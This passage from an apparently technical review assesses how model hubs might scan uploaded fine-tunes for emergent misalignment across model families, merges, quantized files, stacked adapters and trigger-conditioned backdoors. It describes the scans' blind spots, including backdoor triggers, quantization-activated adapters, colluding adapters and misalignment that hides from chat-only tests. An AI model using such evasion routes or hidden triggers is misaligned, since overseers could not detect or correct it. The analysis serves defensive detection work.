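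Syed reports that this pair did well with fewer prompts, and thinks the larger set exposed a poor match between the two models. But all three transfers into Gemma have very wide intervals, which suggests the simpler explanation that almost any direction may separate Gemma's two groups. The groups were 614 standard deviations apart along Gemma's own direction, and a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically picks up about 1/48 of a shift ($1/\sqrt{2304}$). If activations varied equally in every direction, the gap along a random one would be about 13 standard deviations, and the accuracy would be close to 100% or 0%, depending on the direction's sign. An interval of 4% to 97% is roughly what this would produce.

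Real activations vary unevenly, so the estimate is crude. But for Llama, where the gap along its own direction was only 18.6 standard deviations, it puts a random direction's accuracy at about 58%. The transfers into Llama scored 77% to 92%, so the maps probably carried over some information about the direction. However, Syed fitted and tested the maps on the same 115 prompts, so these scores will be higher than they would be on new prompts.

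### Detection needs less than correction, but still lacks a test

Six of the twelve mapped directions reduced stray code substantially, by 13 to 46 responses. To test whether the direction itself was responsible, Syed repeated each subtraction with three controls of the same length: a random direction, a direction at right angles to the mapped one, and a direction from the wrong layer or model. The random direction achieved at least half of the mapped direction's reduction, the threshold for a failed control, in all six cases, and each of the other two controls did so in five.

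This is odd, because in three of the four models, random directions had almost no effect when Syed matched them to the model's own direction. The most likely reason is the length of the vectors. If the mapped vectors are much longer than the models' own directions, controls of the same length are longer too, and subtracting any long enough vector may stop a model from writing code. Syed similarly suspects that the target models are just sensitive to disturbance. Either way, these directions are unsuitable for repairing a model.

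He still concludes that screening across families is feasible, arguing that a direction can separate two groups of activations without controlling behaviour. He is right about the principle, since the mapping from Llama to Gemma had 93% accuracy and no effect on stray code, while the mapping from Qwen to Llama had 77% accuracy and the largest effect. But the failed controls remove what would have been the best independent evidence that the mapped directions are related to misalignment, so the case for screening depends entirely on the accuracy figures.

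Those figures don't show that screening would work because, like Syed's within-model accuracies, they only compare a misaligned fine-tune with its own base. He reports no cross-family test on his one harmless fine-tune, so a direction mapped from Gemma might flag every Llama derivative trained on code. He also gives no accuracies for random directions, which the Gemma results suggest could be high. A fair test would fix the direction, sign and threshold using other families, then apply them to harmful and harmless derivatives of a new base on prompts not used to fit the map.

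Syed also advises auditors to take their reference directions from Gemma or Qwen, because those directions seemed to transfer better than Llama's. But each family had only one misaligned fine-tune, all trained on the same dataset, so the pattern could easily be an accident of these four training runs.

### Carrying over the scoring rule instead

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* extracts the seven trait directions separately from each base model and scales the shifts as before. This removes the need to map vectors between models, so only the rule that turns the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers has to transfer.

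They calibrated the rule on their four 7–9B models together and applied it unchanged to two 14B models, Qwen2.5 14B and Microsoft's Phi-4. Each 14B model had 117 checkpoints, of which 55 were dangerous for Qwen and 49 for Phi-4. For comparison, they also calibrated the rule on each 14B model's own fine-tunes.

| Model | Rule calibrated on | Random forest: missed / falsely flagged | Linear fit: missed / falsely flagged |
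|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Four smaller models | 100% / 0% | 34.5% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Its own fine-tunes | 16.4% / 0% | 30.9% / 0% |
| Phi-4 | Four smaller models | 0% / 7.4% | 0% / 14.7% |
| Phi-4 | Its own fine-tunes | 0% / 5.9% | 0% / 8.8% |

Whether the calibration set includes a model's family is a poor guide to whether a scan will transfer to that model. Transfer to Phi-4 was almost perfect without any calibration models from its family, while the random forest failed badly on Qwen 14B even though the calibration set included a smaller Qwen model. A hub would also get no warning of this failure, because a scan that flags nothing looks the same whether it missed every dangerous model or every upload was safe.

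The random forest, the best method for the smaller models, was the worst for Qwen 14B. The model's dangerous checkpoints must have landed among mostly safe calibration examples. The linear fit kept more of the signal. Without any Qwen 14B calibration, it scored a random dangerous checkpoint higher than a random safe one about 94% of the time. Lowering its cut-off from 6% to 5% would have reduced the misses from 34.5% to 18.2%, with 3.2% false alarms. But as with full fine-tuning, the researchers needed the true labels to find that cut-off.

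Other results from the study help explain why a single rule doesn't suit every model. When the researchers ranked the seven traits by how much each contributed to detection, the rankings for Llama, Mistral and Qwen were almost unrelated, with a median correlation of 0.04. No trait appeared in the best three-trait set for all three models. The main axis of drift was more consistent across models, but Qwen 7B's matched the pooled axis less closely than any other model's (a cosine of 0.81, against 0.96 for Gemma).

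### Models that share their pretraining

Coordinates should carry over much better between two checkpoints from the same pretraining run, because later training starts from the coordinates that pretraining set. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by transplanting a misalignment direction between Qwen2.5-32B checkpoints, which needed no map. In their largest run, injecting the direction made 3.55% of answers misaligned. The rate was 0.55% without an injection, 0.90% with a random direction of the same length, and 0.38% with a sentiment direction.

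Unlike Syed's mapped directions, the transplanted direction clearly outperformed its controls. The 2.83% average across training seeds excludes a fourth seed whose model gave only one misaligned answer in 251, too few to compute a direction from. Stronger injections made the answers less coherent.

Cosine similarity measures more directly how well the direction survives. Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine of about 0.80 between the pretrained model's direction and the chat model's. But activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes unrelated vectors look similar. After whitening, a rescaling that evens out this variation, the cosine fell to about 0.31. Whitened cosines were 0.75 to 0.84 between insecure-code directions from different training seeds, and 0.03 to 0.27 between directions from different harmful datasets. By this measure, the direction changes nearly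 as much between the pretrained and chat models as it does between datasets.

An unwhitened scan might still work, since it would benefit from the higher raw figure of 0.80. But whatever makes that figure high might also make the scan respond to a lot of harmless movement. Nobody has yet taken a direction from one checkpoint of a pretraining run and used it to sort harmful from harmless derivatives of another checkpoint.

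Models of different sizes in the same family are pretrained separately. A direction has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5 7B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5 32B, and Drake and Eberstadt decline to compare measurements along the two as if they were in the same units. The recipe for making a misaligned model organism can also fail at another size. Rank-1 LoRA training on insecure code made the 32B model give misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, while the 7B and 14B models stayed at about 2% or below at every rank tested. A hub that used this recipe on the smaller models would get reference organisms that were barely misaligned.

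### Learning a shared set of features

A crosscoder is a more ambitious way to connect two unrelated models. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns a single list of features for both models, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one on the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They needed activations from whole texts rather than only last tokens, so they had to match up stretches of text that the two tokenizers had split differently. This gave them 100 million pairs of activations.

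To translate a direction $v^A$, they find the shared features whose vectors $d_i^A$ in model A are most similar to it, and average the same features' vectors in model B, weighted by that similarity:

$$v^B\propto\sum_{i\in\text{top }n}\cos(v^A,d_i^A)\,d_i^B$$

They translated directions for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour from Llama to Qwen. None had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the crosscoder's 131,072 features, so these directions weren't just features it had already learned. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy direction made it flatter users in much the same way as Llama did with the original.

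This is encouraging, but the evidence is mainly a comparison of sample answers. As Syed points out, the experiment had no random or orthogonal controls, the tests that his own mapped directions failed. It also steered ordinary chat models and didn't try to detect misaligned fine-tunes.

Syed recommends crosscoders as a non-linear alternative to his ridge maps, but once the top features are chosen, the translation is a weighted sum, as in a linear map. The amount of data may matter more, since the crosscoder had 100 million pairs of activations and Syed had 115 prompts. A ridge map fitted on millions of pairs would be an obvious comparison.

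Some concepts in one model may have no counterpart in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model alone, and found one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Translation uses only the shared features, so it would drop any part of a misalignment direction that depended on model-specific ones.

A hub would also need a crosscoder for each new family, to link that family to a model with known organisms. Training the crosscoder would probably take more computation than making organisms directly from the new base model. The trait-space study's calibration set, for instance, needed only twelve short LoRA runs per model, plus grading.

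### Adapters trained on different pretrained models

Weight scans have the same problem, even when every matrix has the same shape. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) used seven versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The versions had the same architecture but different pretraining data. For each of eight image-classification tasks, they trained a LoRA adapter on every version and compared the resulting updates $\Delta W$.

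Adapters trained for the same task had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.00134 when they were trained on different model versions, compared with 0.424 when they were trained on the same version from different random seeds. The cross-version similarity is about six times what random vectors would give, but it's far too small to be useful to a hub with realistic variation among its uploads.

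The second figure is more encouraging for weight scans within a single base, because the earlier estimate of $r/k$ for barely trained adapters would give only about 0.02 here (16/768). These adapters trained for 4 to 76 passes over their data, which probably gave them time to converge on similar updates. Most people fine-tune language models much more briefly, so a hub shouldn't count on a value as high as 0.424.

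The updates also barely helped versions they weren't trained on. A version's own adapter raised its accuracy by about 30 percentage points, while the sum of the other six versions' adapters raised it by 0.06. When the researchers trained one adapter on all seven versions at once, it did almost as well as the separate ones. A common solution therefore exists, but training separately, as uploaders do, doesn't find it.

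Watanabe and colleagues also found that the sum of all seven adapters worked on every version, because each version responded mainly to its own adapter. If language models behave the same way, one adapter file could contain a harmless update for the base named on its model card and a misaligned update for another base of the same shape. An activation scan on the named base would probably miss the misaligned update.

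### Whether each base needs its own reference set

For now, a hub needs organisms of each base model whose derivatives it wants to pass or fail. The strongest reason is that it needs them to set the threshold. Mapping a direction from another family solves the easier part of the problem, since prompting can already supply trait directions for any base model without organisms. The hub would still need a threshold for the mapped direction, and the Qwen 14B result shows how badly a borrowed threshold can perform.

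Knowledge of which datasets to use does seem to carry over. In the trait-space study, the order of the datasets by how much misalignment they caused was much the same across all six models, and each model's rank correlation with the average was at least 0.78. A hub could therefore make model organisms from a new base model using the datasets that worked on earlier ones, starting with harmful advice. It would have to check each organism's answers before relying on it, because insecure code had little effect on the smaller Qwen models.

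Until a base model has its own model organisms, a hub could score its derivatives with a linear rule calibrated on other models. The hub could then send the highest scorers for behavioural evaluation and list the rest as unscanned.

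## Merged, quantized and stacked derivatives

Most derivatives tested so far were fine-tuned only once, from a known base. Many uploads have also been merged, quantized or fine-tuned again, and each of these steps changes what the two scans measure.

### What a merge does to the weight difference

Suppose someone merges several derivatives of one base and gives derivative $i$ a weight $w_i$, where the weights add up to 1. Each parent is $W_0+\Delta W_i$, so

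$$W_{\text{merged}}=\sum_i w_i\,(W_0+\Delta W_i)=W_0+\sum_i w_i\,\Delta W_i$$

The merged model's weight difference is the weighted sum of its parents' differences. If a misaligned parent has a merge weight of 0.3, the merged model contains that parent's difference at 30% of its original size, added to the other parent's at 70%.

This affects the weight tests differently. If the two parents' updates have equal norms and are at right angles, the merge's projection onto the misaligned update falls to 30%, but its norm falls only to 76% ($\sqrt{0.3^2+0.7^2}$), so the cosine between the merge and the misaligned update is 0.39. The overlap of singular vectors can drop much further. If both parents are rank-16 adapters with similar singular values and no directions in common, the merge's 16 strongest singular vectors all come from the harmless parent, and a scan that kept only those 16 would miss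 the misaligned parent.

The activation shift also shrinks to about 30% if the updates are small enough for the model to respond linearly. In the earlier example with a threshold of 2.5, a parent that projected to 3.0 would contribute only 0.9, and the merge would pass unless the other parent had also shifted in that direction.

The formula doesn't cover merges that combine the $A$ and $B$ matrices of two adapters separately, as some tools do. These merges add cross terms such as $B_1A_2$ that neither adapter contained.

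### Misaligned answers after a merge

Behaviour needn't shrink by the same factor as the weights. A model's answer depends on which continuation scores highest, so a small shift may leave the answer unchanged and a slightly larger one may change it completely. For example, when Nadaf added the persona subspace at increasing strengths, misaligned answers stayed near 0% at first and then rose to 45.4%.

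There are few direct measurements of emergent misalignment after merging. The most thorough are in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026), which used published medical and financial organisms of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Zhou and Rodolà merged each organism with a harmless adapter rescaled to the same size, and also merged the two organisms of each base with each other. The table gives the share of broad misalignment that remained. When both parents were misaligned, the share is relative to the weighted average of their rates.

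| Weight of the first organism | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, harmless partner | Qwen, misaligned partner | Llama, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 19% | 83% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 96% | 91% |

When a misaligned model was merged with a harmless one, broad misalignment had disappeared once the misaligned model's merge weight was down to 0.4. A merge that includes a misaligned model at 0.3 would therefore keep 30% of that model's update, which a weight scan could look for, but it would probably not give broadly misaligned answers.

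Flagging such a merge wouldn't always be a mistake, because the bad advice the organisms had learned to give persisted more than their broad misalignment. At a weight of 0.6, the Qwen medical organism kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad answers to medical questions. The narrow harm persisted significantly more than the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the reverse never happened. A hub that checked flagged models with only the standard questions could clear one that still gives dangerous medical advice.

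When both parent models were misaligned, the merged model stayed misaligned at every merging weight. A shared direction would explain this, since the parents' shifts would add up along it. However, Zhou and Rodolà only graded the models' answers and didn't measure activations.

Their results also show that weight cosine predicts behaviour poorly. If two organisms' updates are at right angles, an equal merge has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, and these merges kept over 90% of the misalignment. In another experiment, Zhou and Rodolà deleted a random half of the entries in an organism's update. This also left a cosine of about 0.71 with the original, but only 1% of the broad misalignment survived. Keeping the largest half of the entries instead preserved 87% to 88%.

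The mixing weight can also be misleading when the parents' updates differ in size. Without the rescaling, mixing in a retrieval adapter that strongly aligned the model removed both the broad and the narrow harm at a weight of 0.1. 90% of the misaligned update remained, so a weight scan could flag a model that behaved well. An activation scan is more likely to classify such a model correctly because it measures the combined effect of both updates.

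The merging rule also affects how much misalignment survives. TIES, a popular rule, discards small entries and resolves sign conflicts between parents. With the misaligned parent weighted at 0.9, it left 48% of Qwen's broad misalignment, compared with 85% for a linear merge. A TIES merge isn't a weighted sum of its parents, so a hub can't predict its score from theirs.

For linear merges, a hub that keeps the parents on file could look for them directly by finding the numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that minimise

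$$\|\Delta W-\alpha\,\Delta W_1-\beta\,\Delta W_2\|_F^2$$

Zhou and Rodolà used this fit for a different purpose, but it would recover the mixing weights of a linear merge almost exactly. They merged only adapters. Merges of fully fine-tuned models also combine changes to parts of the network that adapters don't change, and may behave differently.

### Rounding error in a quantized file

Write $Q(W)$ for a matrix after quantization and $\varepsilon(W)=Q(W)-W$ for its rounding error. A hub that compares a 4-bit upload with the 16-bit base gets

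$$Q(W_0+\Delta W)-W_0=\Delta W+\varepsilon(W_0+\Delta W)$$

The result mixes the fine-tuning update with the rounding error, which may be much larger. Suppose the rounding levels are 0.01 apart and fine-tuning changed every weight by 0.0001. The typical rounding error is then 0.0029 ($0.01/\sqrt{12}$), or 29 times the update. A 4-bit copy of the unmodified base would have almost the same norm, so a scan based on norms would mostly detect the file format.

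The hub can estimate the update better by quantizing the base in the same way before subtracting it. Most weights then round to the same level in both models and cancel out exactly. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes this effect in models trained to forget something, where 4-bit rounding can erase the small updates responsible for the forgetting. In the example, about one weight in a hundred crosses to the next level, where the difference is 0.01 instead of 0.0001. These jumps average out to the true update over many weights, but they are noisy. The expected cosine with the true update is 0.10, compared with 0.03 if the hub subtracts the 16-bit base.

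*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) quantizes both models to 4 bits and measures how much of the update survives by projecting the difference between the quantized models onto the original difference. A high score would offer only limited reassurance for a scan, because the projection ignores noise perpendicular to the original difference. In the example above, the projection is about 100% of the original length, but the cosine is only 0.10.

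Singular vectors help somewhat in separating an adapter's update from rounding noise, because the noise spreads over thousands of directions and the update occupies only a few. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-one update of the size in the example has a singular value of 0.41. If the noise is independent across weights, its largest singular value is about 0.13 when the hub subtracts the 4-bit base, so the update stands out clearly. When the hub subtracts the 16-bit base, that value rises to about 0.37, and the update barely stands out.

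At 8 bits, the levels are about 16 times closer together, so the problem is much smaller. For updates bigger than roughly a tenth of a step, subtracting the 16-bit base is slightly less noisy, because the two models' rounding errors no longer match well enough to cancel.

Quantizing the base doesn't change $BA$, so an adapter shared on its own avoids the problem. But the adapter may have been trained on a quantized base. Syed trained the organisms in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* on 4-bit copies of their bases, as many people do to save memory. An activation scan of such an adapter should use the 4-bit copy for both measurements.

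### Activations and behaviour after quantization

Rounding also shifts activations without any fine-tuning. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) found that average activations moved by 7–11% in NF4, a common 4-bit format, and by 2–3% in an 8-bit format. For a rough comparison, in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, the two Llama fine-tunes that had drifted equally far had moved along the main axis by about 49% of the size of the base's average activation. Rounding is therefore more likely to hide or imitate a weak shift than a strong one. Running the base at the same precision as the fine-tune should remove most of the effect of rounding.

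A hub can probably reuse its 16-bit reference directions for quantized models. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) extracted steering directions separately at each precision. Their cosines with the 16-bit versions were 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in NF4, with Llama's the lowest. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) cautions that such figures need a baseline. Even within one model, two directions estimated from different halves of the same examples won't match perfectly, so a cosine of 0.945 could mean either that quantization rotated the direction or that it made the estimate noisier.

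None of these studies measures how often a broadly misaligned model gives misaligned answers before and after quantization, which is what a hub most needs to know. The nearest evidence concerns other behaviours:

- *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* studied a preference that a model had picked up indirectly from its training data, and reports that quantization reshapes it.
- *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* cites work by Kadadekar in which refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points at 4 bits while the quality of the output held up. Probes of the activations were poor at detecting this damage.
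- *Q-resafe* (2025) fine-tuned models on a few harmful examples. After ten examples, one model complied with 71.2% of harmful requests at 4 bits and 65.4% at 8 bits.
- *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) reviews findings that some safety failures appear only after 4-bit quantization, even though standard measures of text prediction barely change.

Most of this evidence concerns refusals, which a model can lose without becoming broadly misaligned. Still, it suggests that a clean scan of a 16-bit original is weak evidence about the 4-bit copy that somebody else uploads. Attackers can also exploit this gap deliberately. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* that an adapter can change its behaviour once its base is quantized. Deployers should scan and evaluate a model at the precision they will use.

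### Several adapters on one base

People can also load several adapters onto a base model together. The updates usually add at full strength, so the total difference is $\Delta W_1+\dots+\Delta W_n$. The other adapters don't scale down a misaligned one, though they may counteract it. A hub that has stored each adapter's projection onto a reference update can add these projections to get the projection of any stack. It can't add activation projections this way, because each layer receives input from earlier layers that other adapters have also changed.

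Ordinary adapters sometimes combine predictably. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four adapters, for mathematics, code, general language and medicine, to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's score on school mathematics fell by 10.5 percentage points, almost exactly the sum of the changes that the four adapters caused separately. The effect of changing the adapters' strength was less predictable. Halving all four updates reduced the loss to 0.2 points, whereas a proportional effect would have left about 5.

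A hub can't rely on this additivity for safety, because *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed that adapters that look harmless alone can be harmful together. Only testing the combination would reveal this, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. With 10,000 adapters for one base model, there are about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three, even if everyone loads them at full strength. A deployer has only one stack to test, so this check makes far more sense at deployment than at upload.

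### Finding the true base

Both scans need the right base. If a hub subtracts $W_0'$ when the true base is $W_0$, it gets

$$W-W_0'=\Delta W+(W_0-W_0')$$

The second term is the difference between two released models, which may be far larger than anything a fine-tune adds. For a full-size upload, the hub can subtract each candidate base of the same shape and see which leaves the smallest difference. An adapter contains no base weights to compare, so the hub must rely on the base named in the adapter's configuration file.

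Aharon and colleagues found an adapter whose hub page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, although its configuration file named Llama 3. When they applied it to Llama 3.1 and ran ten short prompts, the outputs looked much like those of any working adapter. But adding it to their stack of four lowered the mathematics score from 61.5% to 38.1%. They attribute the drop to the mismatched base, which may be right, but the adapter's update was also nearly three times as large as the next largest. They don't report how the adapter performs on Llama 3, where it might do similar damage.

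To see how common such problems are, Aharon and colleagues randomly sampled 80 public adapters from search results, 40 each for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. Only six passed their audit. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 were listed with a different base model from the one under test, and 11 had updates that the audit classified as close to zero.

The search method inflates the number of mismatches. The researchers searched for adapters by model name and then required one exact version, so an adapter that correctly named version 0.2 of Mistral failed. None of the 40 Mistral adapters passed. The result is a useful caution for people who pick adapters from a search page, but a hub would avoid most of these failures by reading each configuration file and choosing references to match. The audit doesn't show how often the name in the file is wrong.

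The near-empty adapters will pass almost any scan because they hardly change the model. A hub that calibrated its scan with them as the examples of harmless uploads would therefore underestimate how often it flags harmless models that have learned something.

### Fine-tunes of misaligned models

A scan can miss misalignment when the correctly named base is itself misaligned. Suppose someone makes a misaligned derivative with update $\Delta W_1$, and someone else fine-tunes it on cooking recipes, adding $\Delta W_2$, and correctly names the first derivative as the base. Subtracting that base's weights leaves only $\Delta W_2$, the update from the recipes. Similarly, if the first fine-tune shifted activations by 3.0 along the misalignment direction and the second added 0.2, an activation scan that subtracts the named base measures only 0.2.

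This is probably why the trait-space monitor, calibrated on a clean base, never raised an alarm in the nine runs that started from misaligned models. It missed every dangerous checkpoint at every threshold the researchers set between 5% and 30%.

Recalibrating the monitor didn't fix this. At thresholds from 5% to 15%, it flagged every checkpoint, safe or dangerous. Its best results came at around 22%, where it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 10% of safe ones. But the same threshold defined which checkpoints counted as dangerous, so a model that gave misaligned answers a fifth of the time counted as safe.

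A hub could instead trace each upload back to the original release and measure the whole change from there, which would give 3.2 in the example. The trait-space study didn't test this. This approach would probably raise more false alarms, because every harmless fine-tune adds some drift, and Nghiem and colleagues found that a single long run on ordinary instructions set off an alarm based on the main axis alone. The hub's calibration set would need to include some harmless models that had been fine-tuned several times.

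## Misalignment that appears only on a trigger

The derivatives discussed so far give misaligned answers to at least some ordinary questions. Others behave well unless their input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. A hub could scan such a model and find nothing unusual if none of the hub's prompts contains the trigger.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that pass the usual tests but give broadly misaligned answers to prompts that resemble their training data. A hint of this came from the original insecure-code experiment, where GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the researchers made the questions look like coding tasks. *Thought Crime* (Chua and colleagues, 2025) studied emergent misalignment and backdoors (triggers planted on purpose) in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

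### Triggers that nobody planted

Dubiński and colleagues mainly fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on harmful data combined with something that should make the models safer, such as ordinary chat. They then asked the models the usual eight questions with and without a cue from the training data.

| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
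| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 chat examples | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Mention of a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes mixed with safe recipes | Fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The fish figures come from a single question about being bored on a road trip or a fishing trip. The rates in the other rows are averages over all eight questions.

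Without the Python cue, the models trained on mixtures looked aligned even when 90% of the data was insecure code. An uploader who mixes a poor coding dataset with ordinary chat could therefore test the model in good faith and find nothing wrong. Training on chat after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, left some misalignment, but it was about fifty times rarer than in the 20% mixture.

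The teaching result shows that some misalignment remained in GPT-4.1 under the original experiment's security-course control, which had seemed to prevent broad misalignment. This misalignment appeared when a prompt mentioned a class. GPT-4o showed hardly any (0.3%).

Developers sometimes try to prevent emergent misalignment with an inoculation prompt, a system prompt that makes the bad behaviour in the training data seem expected. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then gave misaligned answers under innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt did not cause misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

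They also studied a backdoor from earlier work by Betley and others. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that fitted Hitler's biography, all 90 with the same unusual formatting instruction. The model behaved normally unless it was given that instruction, when it called itself Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the usual questions. An inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters made the Hitler persona rare, but it came back under other system prompts, including one with an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. A tester who tried only prompts that sounded suspicious would have missed that last trigger.

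The trigger can also be a whole type of task. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and others, who gave a misaligned model safety training on chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. A hub that scans with short chat prompts would be testing such a model where its misalignment is least likely to show.

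None of these GPT models could be uploaded to a model hub, but Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the mixing and later-training experiments on DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public.

### What an average over neutral prompts misses

The small adapter from the section on weights shows how an activation scan can miss a trigger. The adapter adds $(6,8)$ to a matrix's output when the input is $(2,7)$, and nothing when the input is $(0,7)$. Suppose the input's first entry is non-zero only when the prompt asks for a Python string. On all other prompts, the derivative's activations are identical to the base model's, so the average shift over those prompts is zero.

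Adding a few prompts with likely triggers doesn't help much if the scan still averages over all prompts. If one prompt in 115 activates the behaviour and shifts the projection by 3.0, the average moves by only 0.026. The scan would also need to record the largest shift on any single prompt, which is a noisier measurement. The weight test suggested earlier, which multiplies $\Delta W$ by the base model's average input, can also miss triggered behaviour because that average comes from neutral prompts.

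In a real model, the separation is unlikely to be perfect because features share directions in the residual stream. Neutral prompts will usually have a small component along the direction that activates the update. If the first entry averaged 0.1 on neutral prompts, the example adapter would add $(0.3,0.4)$, or 5% of its effect on the triggered input. This shift has the same direction as the triggered one, but harmless fine-tuning can easily cause a larger shift.

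Nobody knows whether real conditionally misaligned models leave a detectable residue. Dubiński and colleagues' main experiments tested only behaviour. The best indirect evidence is that the toxic persona latent was already raised in Wang and colleagues' models trained on 5% bad data. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment with 5% insecure code, so some of Wang and colleagues' apparently aligned models may also have been conditionally misaligned. Nobody seems to have checked this, and the two groups used different data mixtures.

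There is also a reason to expect less residue. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and others that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations. If the same is true of unconditional and conditional misalignment, a mixture could suppress the part that a standard reference direction measures and leave the other part in place.

A hub could improve its chances of triggering the misalignment by running the same questions in several contexts, such as a coding template, a lesson, a role-play and an agent's task. Minder and colleagues' method for identifying what a fine-tune is about could suggest which contexts to try. A deployer has an easier job because it can scan the model with the system prompt and output format it plans to use.

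### Spectral statistics of backdoored adapters

The weights contain the triggered behaviour whether or not anyone activates it, so a weight scan can in principle find it without knowing the trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a simple detector of this kind. It takes the update $\Delta W$ to each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) at one layer, and computes five numbers from each:

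- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$
- the Frobenius norm
- the concentration, $E=\sigma_1/\sum_j\sigma_j$
- the entropy, $H=-\sum_j\pi_j\log\pi_j$, where $\pi_j=\sigma_j/\sum_t\sigma_t$
- the kurtosis of the entries of $\Delta W$, which is high when a few entries are far more extreme than the rest.

A logistic regression then turns the twenty numbers into a probability that the adapter has a backdoor. The idea is that a rule such as "write HACKED after the token cf" is simple enough to dominate the update, so most of the update's strength goes into one singular direction. For example, an update with singular values 5, 1, 1 and 1 has a norm of 5.3, a concentration of 0.63 and an entropy of 1.07. An update with four equal singular values of 2.65 has the same norm, but a concentration of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39.

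The researchers trained a separate detector for each of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters per model. They then tested each detector on 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters. All three classified every adapter correctly.

The size of the update contributed little to detection. Ranking a random pair of one benign and one poisoned adapter by the norm of a single matrix's update gave the right order only 57% to 61% of the time, averaged over the four matrices. Concentration gave the right order 75% to 83% of the time, and kurtosis reached 98% in Llama. The best statistic differed from model to model, which is a good reason to use all twenty numbers.

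Despite the perfect score, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 6%, with only 50 benign adapters tested. The detectors also had an easy task, because the poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the calibration set: the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The benchmark's description lists the datasets used to train the benign adapters but not the ordinary data used to train the poisoned ones. If that ordinary data all came from one dataset, the detectors might partly have learned to recognise that dataset.

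In the main test, every adapter had rank 16 and apparently changed only layer 21, but many people train adapters on every layer. In other tests, changing the rank made a modest difference, but a combined measure of how well the two groups separated fell from 0.79 at layer 21 to 0.07 at layer 9. A hub would also need a separate detector for each model family, and building each one the same way would take hundreds of labelled adapters.

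None of the adapters was emergently misaligned, and it's doubtful that the detector would work on one that was. Emergent misalignment affects many different answers, so a single rule may not dominate the update. Concentration and entropy also can't distinguish rank-one model organisms like Soligo and colleagues' from harmless adapters, because every rank-one adapter has a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0, whether it learned bad medical advice or cooking recipes.

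### Classifiers trained on whole adapters

A hub could instead train a neural network to learn which statistics to use. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network, a type more often used on images, directly on adapters' weight updates. For Llama 2 7B, the network's input is 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about a billion numbers per adapter, compared with twenty for the spectral detector. They also released a benchmark of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters.

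Their classifiers were 98% to 100% accurate on the kinds of attack they were trained to detect. These included attacks using two datasets that teach a model to write toxic text when a trigger is present, which is the closest either detector comes to conditional misalignment. But those datasets contained the toxic replies themselves, whereas emergent misalignment goes well beyond what the model was taught.

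Accuracy usually fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on one of four attacks and tested it on another, accuracy was between 50% (chance) and 64% in eleven of the twelve combinations. The scores still put random pairs in the right order 66% to 99% of the time, so much of the failure came from a threshold that didn't fit the new attack, as in the trait-space study.

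Sun and colleagues improved this by training each classifier on three attacks at once, with a method that groups similar adapters together, and then averaging the weights of three such classifiers. This raised accuracy on the fourth attack to 90–95%. It is the paper's most encouraging result for a hub, although all four attacks used the same news-classification task.

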